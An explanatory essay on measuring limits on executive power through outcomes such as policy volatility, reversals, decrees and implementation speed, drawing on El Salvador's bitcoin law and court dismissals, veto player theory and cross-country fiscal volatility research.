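# Measuring limits on executive power by results: policy volatility, reversals, decrees and speed

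## Veto power on paper and in practice

Presidents, prime ministers and their cabinets usually depend on legislatures to pass their bills, courts to uphold their decisions and officials to carry them out, and any of these may refuse. Political scientists call the resulting limits executive constraints, and have mostly measured them by reading constitutions and counting the institutions that can block decisions. A smaller body of work looks at how much a government's policies swing, how often someone reverses them, how often the government rules by decree, and how long it takes to carry out what it announces. Researchers use that record to try to infer who can block the government in practice.

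In El Salvador the two approaches give different answers. Constitute Project's *El Salvador 1983 (rev. 2014)* reproduces a text of the constitution that predates the 2025 amendments. That text divides the state into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, and forbids any person or institution to exercise the powers of all three. The Legislative Assembly sets up the monetary system and decides which foreign currencies may circulate. A Constitutional Chamber of five Supreme Court judges can strike down any law, and any citizen may ask it to. The Assembly can remove those judges only with the votes of two-thirds of its deputies, and only for causes already set by law.

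On Saturday 5 June 2021, President Nayib Bukele told a bitcoin conference in Miami that El Salvador would soon make bitcoin legal tender. The bill reached the Assembly late the following Tuesday, and deputies passed it within hours, with 62 of 84 votes (Forkast 2021). In January 2025 Bukele sent the Assembly an amendment that made accepting bitcoin voluntary, and deputies approved it minutes later by 55 votes to 2, according to *Lawmakers in El Salvador rush new bitcoin reform after IMF deal* (O'Boyle and Barrera 2025).

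Every body on the constitutional list existed on both dates, and the Assembly voted on both measures, but the membership of those bodies had changed. Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, had won the legislative elections of February 2021. At the new Assembly's first session on 1 May, five weeks before the Miami video, deputies dismissed all five constitutional judges and installed judges loyal to the president, then replaced the attorney general minutes later, as Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*. They had 64 votes, eight more than two-thirds. The judges used their power to rule the dismissal unconstitutional, and the deputies responded by voting out the attorney general as well, according to Webber's *In El Salvador, new legislative assembly dismisses all constitutional chamber judges* (2021). The International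 Commission of Jurists' *El Salvador* (2021) described the charges against the judges as vague and chiefly related to rulings that had struck down the government's pandemic measures.

### The terms

A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) contrasts Greece, where only parliament must agree to a new law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president. The *status quo* is the policy that stays in force if nobody changes it. For example, if the law carries last year's budget forward when no new one passes, last year's budget is the status quo.

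A *veto point* is a step in a procedure at which someone can stop an action, such as the eight business days in which a Salvadoran president may return a bill to the Assembly. Health policy scholars did much to develop the idea. In *Political Arenas*, Immergut (1990) reviewed episodes in which governments introduced or revised national health insurance, choosing cases where the actors had the same interests. If doctors want the same thing everywhere but get it only in some countries, their wishes can't explain the difference, and the points where a procedure lets them intervene are an obvious candidate. A veto point can also outlast the people willing to use it. Constitutional review remained in Salvadoran law after the judges who had exercised it were removed in May 2021.

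A *formal count* measures constraint by adding up the institutions with a legal right to block. For an ordinary Salvadoran law in 2021, a count from the legal text alone gives three: the Assembly, the president and the Constitutional Chamber. Published country indices such as CHECKS and POLCON, which Henisz and Zelner compare in *Measures of Political Risk*, are more refined measures based on the same idea.

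*Effective veto power* is the ability to stop or change an action in practice, whatever the law says. Tsebelis gives the example of the British House of Lords. He treats it as a chamber without a veto, but it has killed bills by delaying them until an election came and the government dropped them. An *outcome-based measure* infers effective veto power from what governments do and how fast they do it.

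### Where law and practice separate

Party control is the most common reason that a veto on paper goes unused in practice. When the executive's own party controls the legislature, legislators can still refuse the executive's proposals but seldom want to. Tsebelis accounts for this in his method of counting veto players. The analyst lists the institutions that must agree, replaces any institution under a stable majority with the parties that make up that majority, and then removes every player whose agreement adds no further obstacle because others with the same or more demanding preferences must agree anyway. The French presidency shows why the last step matters. The president has the same legal powers whether or not he belongs to the parliamentary majority, but when he does, his signature on a government ordinance is a formality. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing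 majority, he refused to sign, and the government had to take the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills.

CHECKS and POLCON also adjust for party alignment, so not every formal count relies on the constitution alone. Either index should give El Salvador a lower score once Nuevas Ideas held both the presidency and the Assembly. But even a careful count of blocking opportunities can mislead. *Veto points revisited*, a comparison of market-oriented health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary during the 2000s, starts from the puzzle that Slovakia's opposition had more opportunities to block than Hungary's, yet the Slovak government got its radical reforms through.

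Courts are harder to score than legislatures because judges do not sit under party labels. Tsebelis leaves courts out of his basic count of veto players, but later argues that a court that interprets the constitution must be counted as an additional one. Whether it acts as one depends on its judges. The Salvadoran constitution barred anyone who had held the presidency for more than six months of the previous term from standing again. The Supreme Court nevertheless let Bukele run in 2024, and he won, according to the German broadcaster DW. This required no change to the articles on judicial review. Henisz and Zelner are unsure whether an independent judiciary can arise or survive without an independent legislature, and so whether POLCON should count it separately. El Salvador gives their doubt some support, because the new Assembly removed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber on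 its first day.

Formal counts of vetoes also leave out people who have no legal right to refuse an action but whose work it requires, such as those who draft the order, change the payment system or drive the van. Between 4:34 and 9:57 p.m. on 31 July 2025, the Salvadoran Assembly approved and ratified constitutional amendments that allow indefinite presidential re-election. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) explains that, to hold the second vote, deputies produced certificates that the official gazette had already published the amendments. The gazette office acted quickly. Its clerks have no veto over the constitution, but a slow or reluctant office could have pushed ratification to another day.

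A legal requirement for an official's consent can also provide almost no protection. A Salvadoran president's decree has no legal authenticity unless the responsible minister or vice-minister communicates it. This creates a formal veto point, but the president appoints and removes ministers, so one who refuses can expect to be replaced quickly.

Outsiders can limit a government more than its domestic opponents can. El Salvador amended its bitcoin law in January 2025 after a $1.4 billion loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, which had pressed for businesses to be free to decline bitcoin. The Fund has no seat in the Assembly, and no count of Salvadoran veto players includes it, but it changed a policy that the opposition had been unable to change.

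Practice can also be tighter than the law, though in all but one of these cases it is looser or simply different. For years the treaties of the European Community allowed its Council of Ministers to take some decisions by qualified majority, but a political understanding, the Luxembourg compromise, made unanimity the norm. This gave each government a veto that was not in the written rules. Member states signed the Single European Act in the mid-1980s, and Tsebelis credits the move to real majority voting under it with the hundreds of measures that completed the single market within five years. A researcher who had coded the earlier rules from the treaty would have struggled to explain why the Community was so slow.

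Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, puts identifying the relevant veto players first among the problems that empirical studies in this field face. The Salvadoran and European cases suggest why. To get the list right, an analyst needs to know who obeys whom, who would dare to refuse and who could be replaced within a day, and constitutions contain very little of this information.

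### Four kinds of record

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, recommends starting from the policies governments carry out and working backward to the institutions behind them. Outcome-based measures can go further and do without the list of institutions. There are four types, which differ in the raw data they use.

*Policy volatility* is how much a policy varies over time for reasons other than changed circumstances. To measure it, researchers typically take a yearly series such as government spending, remove the changes that recessions and similar events explain, and report the standard deviation of what remains, which shows how far a typical year is from the average.

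A *policy reversal* is the repeal, suspension or other undoing of a policy that a government has adopted or announced. The data on reversals are dated lists of laws, orders and announcements, each matched to whatever later undid it. For example, the 2021 bitcoin law required businesses to accept the currency unless they lacked the technology, and the 2025 amendment removed that requirement. Such a list would record a gap of about three and a half years between the two.

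A *decree* is a binding directive that the executive issues without a prior vote of the legislature, such as a US executive order. Researchers count decrees in official gazettes and registers, often alongside ordinary laws. Neither bitcoin measure would appear in a count of decrees, because a president with a compliant Assembly has little need for them.

*Implementation time* runs from the public announcement of an action to the date it takes effect in practice. By this measure, El Salvador's bitcoin law took about three months. Most of that was a 90-day grace period, which Baker McKenzie's *El Salvador becomes the first country in the world to approve bitcoin* (2021) noted, although the constitution requires only eight days between a law's publication and its entry into force. Nobody was blocking the law during that period. A researcher who measured only to the Assembly's vote would record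 four days and form a very different picture of the country.

These measures are appealing partly for practical reasons. Gazettes appear continuously, so researchers can update decree counts or lists of dates every month, while indices of institutions generally come out once a year. Volatility is the exception, since a standard deviation of annual spending takes years to build up. These measures also avoid asking experts how independent a court is. Researchers must still judge which decrees are important and whether an amendment amounts to a reversal, but a second researcher can check those decisions against the documents.

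The larger hope is that results will show a loss of constraint before any law changes. El Salvador's sequence fits this reasonably well. The judges were removed in May 2021, and a law creating a new legal tender passed within hours in June. The formal rules for amending the constitution loosened much later. Amnesty International's *El Salvador* (2025) records warnings in May 2024 and February 2025 about the reform of Article 248, which removed one of the requirements for amendments. An index based only on the constitutional text would have shown no change for about three years. Measuring results has a smaller advantage over an index with a party adjustment, because that index could have moved as soon as the election results of February 2021 took effect.

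Henisz and Zelner would object that records such as a count of reversals or a table of dates look backward. They criticized economic statistics and investors' ratings of political risk, which gave little warning of the East Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. They argue that such figures follow recent trends and miss the underlying chance that a government will change the rules, which depends on whether anyone could stop it. The objection is strongest when the record shows little change, since a government that has left policy alone for ten years may be free to overturn it tomorrow. A sudden break in the record is better evidence that something has changed, though a landslide election or an emergency can produce one too.

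Governments are now bringing AI into administrative work, and an executive that uses it may begin to act much faster. This could happen because staff complete the same reviews and consents in less time, or because actions no longer pass through people who could once have stopped them. Could anyone tell which from the record of results?

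## What results can and cannot show about veto power

Results can show who holds blocking power only if governments behave differently when somebody can block them. The theory of veto players explains when to expect this difference. Tsebelis presents the theory mostly in two dimensions, but one is enough for the main ideas. The possible levels of a policy, such as annual housing spending, are then points on a line. Every person or body involved has one favourite point and prefers policies closer to it.

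### One policy on a line

Spending starts at the status quo of 60. An executive who wants 80 takes office, followed some years later by a successor who wants 30. Both need the consent of one veto player, a chamber of parliament that wants 40. The chamber will accept only proposals closer to 40 than 60 is, which are those between 20 and 60. In general, a veto player who wants *v* will accept any point between the status quo *s* and its mirror image on the other side of *v*, 2*v* − *s*.

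The executive who wants 80 would gain from any figure between 60 and 100. None of those figures is in the chamber's range, so spending stays at 60. The successor would gain from any figure between 0 and 60, which overlaps with the chamber's range from 20 to 60. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can defeat the status quo its *winset*. The successor proposes 30, and the chamber agrees because 30 is only 10 points from what it wants, while 60 is 20 points away. Spending has therefore moved 30 points over the two terms.

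Without the chamber, spending rises from 60 to 80 and then falls to 30. The same two executives move it a total of 70 points, more than twice as much as with the chamber.

The result also depends on who makes the proposal. If the chamber drafted the bill and the successor could only accept or reject it, the chamber would propose 40, and total movement would be 20 points instead of 30. Tsebelis argues that governments usually have the advantage of proposing in parliamentary systems and legislatures have it in presidential ones. Two countries whose politicians want the same things could therefore have different records of policy change.

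Now suppose that there is no chamber and that both executives want spending of 60. Spending never changes, although nobody could have stopped either executive from changing it. Because spending changed more under the executives who faced a veto player, an analyst who ranked these cases by total change would rate the least constrained government as the most constrained. Ganghof describes Tsebelis's theory as one about the *potential* for policy change, which a government may choose not to use.

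### Why change is better evidence than stillness

If spending jumps from 60 to 80, either nobody could block the increase or those who could have blocked it let it through. If spending stays at 60, somebody may have blocked the executive, but the executive may also have been content with that level, busy with something else or unable to organize the change.

A large policy change is stronger evidence that nobody can block the government than a quiet year, one without such a change, is that somebody can. Suppose a government makes a large change in one year out of twenty when somebody can block it, and in one year out of four when nobody can. A large change in a given year is then five times as likely under the unconstrained government, while a quiet year is only 1.27 times as likely under the constrained one (0.95 divided by 0.75). Ten quiet years in a row would be more than ten times as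 likely under the constrained government if each year were independent of the others. But an executive who was happy with a policy last year is probably still happy with it this year, so ten quiet years under one leader may be little stronger evidence than one.

Even a large change doesn't prove that there was no veto player, since the chamber consented to the cut from 60 to 30. A reversal can be stronger evidence. If spending rose from 60 to 80 and then fell to 30, a veto player would have accepted the rise only if it wanted more than 70, the midpoint of that move, and the cut only if it wanted less than 55. No veto player with fixed preferences could have agreed to both. But if spending fell back only to 70, a chamber that wanted 72 could have approved both moves. The path rules out a veto player with fixed preferences only if policy returns at least to where it started. Even then, the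 chamber's preferences may have changed because it changed hands at the same election as the executive.

### Two tests of the theory

Researchers can test the model's predictions by identifying the veto players first and then looking at the results. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, examined laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He drew them from NATLEX, the International Labour Organization's database of labour law, and from an international encyclopedia of labour law. The veto players were mostly the parties in each governing coalition, along with any president or upper chamber that had a veto and differed politically from the coalition.

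Tsebelis found that governments whose veto players stood further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. The relationship held after controlling for how long each government lasted and how far it stood ideologically from its predecessor. Both controls matter because a longer-lived government has more time to legislate, and a government that disagrees with the last one wants to undo more of its work. The relationship was stronger among coalitions that needed every member's votes for a majority. That fits the theory, since a coalition with votes to spare can sometimes pass a law without the partner who objects.

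American evidence looked less favourable to the theory. David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was split. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill unless three-fifths of the Senate votes to end debate. The minority party has almost always had enough seats to use it, so on this account the opposition had a veto even under unified government. The explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much freedom the theory gives analysts, who can usually find another veto player to add when results don't vary with the ones already listed.

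In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) later ran a test on constitutional amendments in 94 democracies. His index of rigidity adds up the share of votes an amendment needs in each elected body, and in a referendum if there is one. Greece, for example, requires three-fifths in one parliament and, after an election, a simple majority in the next, so it scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Where two chambers must agree, he raises the score according to how much their party makeup differs. Scores run from 0.5 to 1.51.

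The average country amended its constitution about once every four years. A rise of one standard deviation in rigidity went with just over 0.06 fewer amendments a year, a standardized coefficient of −0.335. Rigidity is the only predictor in this regression, so squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation it accounts for, about 11 percent. The rules therefore make a difference, but they don't explain most of the variation in how often countries amend their constitutions.

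Tsebelis expected constitutional rigidity to predict the number of amendments only loosely, because easy amendment rules permit changes without causing them. Countries with rigid constitutions should cluster near zero amendments, while those with flexible ones might amend often or rarely. If that is right, both the average number of amendments and the spread around it should fall as rigidity rises. An ordinary regression estimates only the average, so he used a heteroskedastic regression, which lets rigidity affect the spread as well. The table gives the improvement in fit at each step as a likelihood-ratio statistic. Each *p* is the probability of an improvement at least that large if the added effect did not exist.

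| Amendments counted | Improvement when rigidity can affect the average | Further improvement when it can also affect the spread |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.35 (*p* = 0.004) | 1.42 (*p* = 0.23) |
| Significant and fundamental | 5.67 (*p* = 0.017) | 10.51 (*p* = 0.001) |
| Fundamental only | 3.21 (*p* = 0.073) | 62.18 (*p* < 0.001) |

A constitution's rigidity strongly predicts how much the frequency of fundamental amendments varies among countries, but only weakly predicts the average frequency. This would be expected if vetoes prevent change and their absence merely allows it. Some of the pattern may be arithmetic, though, because a frequency cannot fall below zero and so has little room to vary where fundamental amendments are very rare. The ratings of the amendments' importance are also somewhat uncertain, since they came from between one and six respondents per country, and Tsebelis scored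 the countries himself when nobody replied.

Tsebelis separated important amendments from trivial ones because politicians calculate more carefully when a lot is at stake, and drop proposals they expect to lose. Research on ordinary laws also supports the distinction. He cites a study of US federal legislation by Howell and colleagues, in which divided government cut the output of landmark laws by about 30 percent, made no real difference to laws of the next rank and increased the number of trivial ones. A researcher who counted all laws equally could have concluded that divided government makes Congress more productive.

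Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied 790 past and present constitutions and found that amendment rules had no significant effect. They credited a country's "amendment culture" instead, which they measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis objects that past amendments are a poor measure of culture, and that a sample that includes dictatorships will contain constitutions that nobody obeys. He uses only the democratic years of countries that score at least 6 on Polity, an index of democracy. In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) again confines the argument to democracies where the rule of law prevails.

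That restriction is reasonable for his purpose but awkward for anyone trying to detect a loss of constraint. The theory has its best support in countries where governments follow the rules, but an outcome-based measure would be most valuable where the government may have stopped following them. Both tests also use veto players to predict results. They give good reason to expect few significant laws from a divided coalition, but a country with few significant laws doesn't necessarily have a divided coalition, because a united government that likes things as they are will also pass few.

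### What else moves policy

Changes in parties' preferences can change policy results even when institutions stay the same. Kathleen Bawn's research on German budgets, which Tsebelis summarizes, found that spending on programmes the Social Democrats favoured rose significantly when they joined a grand coalition in 1966, but stayed flat after they became the senior party in a new coalition in 1969. They had more cabinet seats but now depended on the Free Democrats, who wanted to hold spending down. A reader who saw only the budget figures could equally suppose that the Social Democrats had already got everything they wanted.

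The level of a policy is an even poorer guide to veto power than how much the policy changes. Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern of deficits, and Tsebelis uses this to explain why deficits stayed high in Italy and low in Switzerland. The size of a government's deficit therefore doesn't show whether veto players are constraining it.

*Shocks* can change what everyone wants at once. In the earlier example, the executive wants 80 and the chamber wants 40. If a housing crisis persuades the chamber that 75 is now the right figure, it will accept 80, and spending rises by 20 points. An executive with no chamber to block it would leave the same record. Outside pressure can also change what a government wants, as the IMF loan did with El Salvador's bitcoin law.

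*State capacity* is a government's practical ability to do what it has decided, which depends on things like staff, tax revenue and working records. Suppose nobody can block the executive who wants 80, but the housing ministry can plan and build only enough to raise spending by four points a year. The increase takes five years, and in any one of those years the government looks constrained. If the ministry then doubles its capacity, policy moves twice as fast, although nobody has lost a veto.

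*Anticipated reactions* are harder to account for because they leave little evidence. If the executive who wants 80 expects the chamber to refuse, there may be no bill, debate or vote, even though the chamber has decided the outcome. In France, anticipation was visible when control of parliament passed between left and right. According to Tsebelis, majorities on both sides copied the Constitutional Council's exact wording into their laws so that it would not strike them down. Counting only the laws the Council struck down would therefore understate its influence.

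An executive who expects a refusal may also go around it, which is one reason a rise in decrees is an ambiguous sign of power. In Italy, Matteo Renzi had two legal routes to amend the constitution. Because his plan took powers away from the Senate, he had no hope of winning two-thirds of the senators, so he used the route that required simple majorities and a referendum. Voters rejected the plan. Charles de Gaulle also misjudged the public when he lost a referendum in 1969. Such open defeats happen largely because leaders guess wrong, so a count of them partly measures how well leaders predict their opponents.

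Anticipation can shape which institutions exist and who controls them. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that a potential coalition was more likely to form if it would control a restrictive veto institution, such as an upper house with an absolute veto. They also found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish these institutions unless the parties' strengths there consistently matched those in the main chamber. If so, many of the strong upper houses that survive will seldom need to block the government. The rarity of their vetoes would be weak evidence of what they would do if a hostile majority took them over.

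### Rulers' choices or limits on rulers

Economists had been using indicators such as the risk that a government will seize private property as evidence of good institutions. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2004) objected that these indicators record what rulers choose to do, not what limits them. A dictator who leaves property alone for his own reasons gets a good score, even though nobody could stop him if he changed his mind. The same objection applies to every measure in this family. Spending volatility, for example, may be low because the executive chose to keep spending steady, not because anyone could have blocked a change.

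Large policy changes are easier to interpret than stability. If a ruler decides to double a budget and it doubles, the record shows both the choice and that nobody stopped it. Stability is a serious problem because the ruler may have wanted no change. The best way to address this is to look at what happens when the person in charge wants something different. Suppose an executive who wants spending of 30 replaces one who wanted 60. If spending promptly falls to 30, the earlier stability was probably a choice. If spending stays near 60 although the new executive is trying to cut it, something is preventing the cut. If policy stays the same through three or four changes of leader with conflicting aims, contentment is no longer a believable explanation. The 1999 labour-law study used a related idea when it accounted for the ideological distance between each government and the one before.

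This reply requires researchers to know what executives want, which they must infer from manifestos, speeches or party positions. Leaders who expect a refusal may never announce their aim, so anticipated reactions distort this evidence as well. Rulers who stay for decades provide very few tests, and they are often the ones whose limits are most in doubt. A policy might also survive a change of leader because the administration is too weak to change it. Constitutional rules would not settle the matter either, since El Salvador's judges had formal powers and were dismissed anyway.

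### How vetoes can encourage extreme laws

The account so far, in which veto players only reduce policy movement, is incomplete, as Stephenson (2013) shows in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* The usual argument is that dividing legislative power makes laws rarer, because agreement is harder to reach, and more moderate, because everyone with a veto demands concessions. In his formal model, the same divisions also make a law harder for opponents to repeal, which gives a faction that briefly has enough power to pass an extreme law more reason to do it.

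For example, suppose a party controls every body whose consent it needs, but only for one four-year term. Passing an extreme law would take 10 units of effort and lost support, and the party would gain 2 units for each year the law stayed in force. If the other side can repeal the law as soon as it wins the next election, the party can expect to gain only 8 units, so it won't pass it. Now suppose the party knows it will keep one chamber for another four years, and that chamber can block repeal. The law will last eight years and bring the party 16 units, so the party passes it.

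A country with many veto players could therefore see fewer large changes than its neighbours and yet have some that are more extreme. A single sweeping law shows only that nobody with the power to stop it did so at the time. The party that passed it may have gone so far because it expected veto players to protect the law later. More evidence comes when a government that dislikes the law takes office. If it tries to repeal the law and fails in the legislature, the country had effective veto players after all. If it repeals the law within weeks, it probably faced no effective veto either.

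## How much policy swings

Most research on policy volatility uses government spending, because nearly every country reports it each year in much the same form. But spending rises and falls for many reasons that have little to do with veto power. In a recession, some spending, such as unemployment benefit, grows automatically, and governments often add more to soften the slump. The rest of the movement comes from things like elections, changes of party and leaders' changes of mind. If veto players matter, they should reduce the volatility from these sources.

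Fatás and Mihov (2003) call that part discretionary policy. Their paper, *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, set out the now-standard way to isolate it and estimated it for 91 countries between 1960 and 2000.

### From a budget to a single figure

For each country *i* and year *t*, they fit this equation:

ΔGᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢΔYᵢₜ + γᵢΔGᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δᵢWᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

*G* stands for government spending and *Y* for GDP, both adjusted for inflation and expressed as logarithms. Δ means the change since the previous year, so ΔG and ΔY are roughly annual growth rates. The coefficient β is the extra spending growth that usually goes with one more point of output growth. The equation includes last year's spending growth because increases tend to carry over. *W* is a set of further controls, which in the main version are a time trend, inflation and inflation squared. The residual, ε, is the spending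 growth that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. A country's policy volatility is the standard deviation of its residuals.

This example uses six years of invented data and, to keep it short, only one explanatory variable, output growth. All figures are percentages, and the best-fitting line is spending growth = 1 + 0.5 × output growth.

| Year | Output growth | Spending growth | Growth predicted by the line | Residual |
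|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The squared residuals are 4, 1, 0, 1, 9 and 9. Their average is 4, and its square root is 2, so a typical discretionary change in this country is two percentage points. Spending did not grow in year 3 or year 6. Year 3 was a recession year, when this government would usually freeze spending, so the residual is zero. Year 6 was a boom year, so the same freeze counts as a discretionary cut of three points.

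The full equation has six coefficients, so with only six years of data it would fit perfectly and the estimated volatility would be zero. Fatás and Mihov kept only countries with at least 25 years of data.

They also had to allow for the fact that spending can raise output in the same year, which would make an ordinary regression count part of a government's own decision as a response to the economy. To avoid this, they estimated β from the part of output growth predicted by oil prices and earlier growth, inflation and spending. Their conclusions hardly changed when they used an ordinary regression instead. For twenty OECD countries, they rebuilt the measure from the OECD's estimates of how budgets respond to growth, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.93. The method therefore seems fairly robust to technical choices. It gives a typical discretionary change of 3.9 percent in Portugal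 and 2.6 percent in Spain.

### Vetoes and volatility across countries

Fatás and Mihov then compared each country's volatility with its score on POLCON, Henisz's index of political constraints, which runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient was −1.869 with volatility measured in logarithms, so a country that scores 0.1 higher on the index has spending that is about 17 percent less volatile. The index alone accounted for 54 percent of the variation in volatility among countries.

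Policy was about 2.6 times as volatile in presidential systems as in parliamentary ones in a simple comparison. Fatás and Mihov expected a difference because a president can change policy without risking a vote of no confidence. The ratio fell to about 1.5 once they accounted for political constraints, the voting system and the number of elections, so much of the gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups. Whether a country elected its legislature by majority or proportional rules made no detectable difference to volatility.

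*Policy Volatility, Institutions, and Economic Growth* (Fatás and Mihov, 2013) mainly examined how policy volatility affects growth. Using data from 93 countries, it found that one standard deviation more volatility lowered long-term growth by about 0.74 percentage points in panel estimates, which follow countries over time, and by more than one point in estimates that compare countries with one another.

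Henisz (2004), in *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, directly tested whether checks and balances make policy less volatile. Many researchers had assumed so, he noted, but few had tested it. He found that they reduce the volatility of both government spending and revenue. He also compared two prominent measures of checks and balances, and examined nine types of fiscal policy separately in periods of economic stability and upheaval.

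The distinction between calm and crisis matters because vetoes can add to measured volatility. In a 2002 draft of *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, Fatás and Mihov explain that a coalition may be unable to agree on cuts when tax revenue falls, and so have to correct later. Suppose the equation predicts a 2 percent cut during a slump, but the coalition partners can't agree and spending stays level. Two years later the equation predicts growth of 2 percent, and the coalition makes its 2 percent cut. The residuals are +2 and −4. A government that needed nobody's consent and cut on time would have residuals of zero in both years, so it would look more constrained than the coalition.

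### Countries that gained strong constraints

Countries differ in many ways besides their vetoes, so changes within a country are better evidence than comparisons between countries. *Institutions, Volatility and Investment* (Besley and Mueller, 2017) counts constraints on the executive as strong only at the top of Polity IV's seven-point scale, where bodies such as the legislature have at least as much authority as the executive in most areas. Between 1983 and 2012, 33 countries in the paper's data moved into or out of that category.

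The volatility of economic growth is a less direct measure of government decisions than the volatility of spending. Between 1970 and 2010, GDP per person grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year under strong constraints on the executive and 1.9 percent under weak ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The variance of growth was about 3.5 times higher under weak constraints, which makes the standard deviation nearly twice as large. The pattern was similar among only the countries that had spent at least five years under each.

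Besley and Mueller explain this with a model in which an executive's policies turn out either well or badly, and a legislature can replace them with a policy whose results fall in between. For example, suppose good policies produce growth of 4 percent, bad ones produce none, and each is equally likely. Growth then averages 2 percent but swings widely. If the legislature always insists on a policy that produces 2 percent growth, the average stays the same and the swings disappear. This result assumes that the legislature's alternative is never worse than the executive's worst policy. If the legislature could force a worse one, it might make growth less stable.

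Investors seem to value the stability. Using Dutch central bank records, Besley and Mueller found that Dutch investment in a country rose by about 82 percent after it adopted strong constraints, or about 90 percent when they compared individual sectors. Data from the OECD and the UN's trade and development agency showed smaller increases, of 52 and 39 percent. Inflows showed no upward trend beforehand and rose about a year after the change. Only the last step on the scale, from 6 to 7, appeared to matter. Besley and Mueller estimate that Poland and Argentina would have received less than half as much investment if their growth had not become steadier.

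These average effects are large, but they are little help in judging any one government. Output per person fell in 32 percent of years under weak constraints and 22 percent under strong ones. A fall in any given year is therefore only about 1.45 times as likely under weak constraints, and a bad harvest or a banking crisis could cause one under either.

The Polity score also depends partly on how governments behave. Besley and Mueller report that its coders pay close attention to whether the executive actually relied on another body's support to carry out policy. If a president changes course abruptly and nobody objects, coders might lower the country's score. Some of the link between weak constraints and instability could then come from how coders assign the scores.

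### Working back from volatility to vetoes

All these studies use institutions to predict volatility. Using volatility to measure effective veto power means inferring in the opposite direction, which works only if the two are closely related. When political constraints explain 54 percent of the variation in volatility, knowing a country's volatility narrows the spread of its likely constraint scores by only about a third, because the remaining spread is √(1 − 0.54), or 68 percent, of the original.

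Portugal and Spain show that the result can mislead. If POLCON alone explained the gap between Portugal's 3.9 percent and Spain's 2.6 percent, the coefficient of −1.869 would put Spain about 0.22 higher on the index, more than a fifth of the scale. Yet both countries were dictatorships until the mid-1970s and parliamentary democracies for the rest of the century. Real differences in veto power could explain some of the gap, but so equally could Portugal's smaller economy or its 1974 revolution.

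The argument that volatility reflects constraint is also circular, because the best evidence for it is volatility's correlation with indices such as POLCON, which outcome-based measures are supposed to improve on. If a president quietly gains control of a court and the index doesn't reflect it, the correlation across the 90 countries with a POLCON score can't show whether volatility would have, because the researchers had no better record of who could really block policy.

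Fatás and Mihov's results for different groups of countries are another reason for caution. The table shows the coefficient on political constraints and the share of variation that their four political variables explain together: constraints, presidential or parliamentary government, the voting system and the number of elections.

| Countries | Number | Coefficient on constraints | Variation explained |
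|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | −1.377 | 55% |
| OECD members | 25 | −1.711 | 48% |
| Rich | 28 | −2.205 | 43% |
| Poor | 60 | −0.627 | 18% |
| Without large spending jumps | 65 | −1.159 | 59% |

Most of the variation in political constraints is between rich and poor countries, so part of the overall relationship comes from comparing countries like Sweden and Chad. Among poorer countries, politics explains less than a fifth of the variation in volatility. Even if constraints accounted for that entire share, knowing a poor country's volatility would narrow the likely range of its constraints score by only about a tenth. Many of the countries where the law is a bad guide to practice are in this group.

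Later work links volatility more clearly to institutions in general than to vetoes in particular. Arroyo Marioli, Fatás and Vasishtha (2023), in *Fiscal Policy Volatility and Growth in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies*, applied a similar method to 184 countries from 1990 to 2021. Political constraints and control of corruption together explained close to 40 percent of the variation in volatility. Income per person stopped being a significant predictor once they included these two variables, which suggests that the link with institutions doesn't just reflect wealth. Their fullest model, which added fiscal rules, openness to foreign capital, the exchange-rate system and dependence on natural resources, explained up to 72 percent, but political constraints were no longer significant in it. Vetoes may work partly through arrangements like fiscal rules, or well-governed countries may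 simply tend to have both.

In the European Union, Albuquerque (2010) found that better fiscal institutions reduced volatility in 25 member states between 1980 and 2007, while political factors mostly made no difference. By contrast, Agnello and Sousa (2014), in *The determinants of the volatility of fiscal policy discretion*, found that government crises, less democracy and presidential systems were all associated with more volatile policy across 113 countries. They also linked less flexible exchange rates to lower volatility, the opposite of what Arroyo Marioli and colleagues found. The studies cover different countries and years, and their disagreement suggests that a formula for estimating veto power from volatility would change with the sample.

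### Where the measure breaks down

The most serious practical problem is that the data are annual, so measuring volatility takes several years of data. Fatás and Mihov calculated one figure per country for the whole period, so Portugal's 3.9 percent covers dictatorship, revolution and democracy. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues followed changes over time using five-year windows, which are still longer than a US presidential term. They found that volatility in emerging and developing economies had generally declined since the 1990s.

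An executive that suddenly began to act faster could finish its term before this measure clearly showed the change. A four-year term produces only four residuals. If residuals follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have to be about two-thirds higher than in the previous 25 years for a conventional statistical test to find the increase significant. By October 2026, a government that took office in January 2025 had only one complete calendar year of accounts, which is too little to calculate a standard deviation. Quarterly accounts would supply more observations, but where a government sets its budget once a year, the four quarters mostly reflect the same decision.

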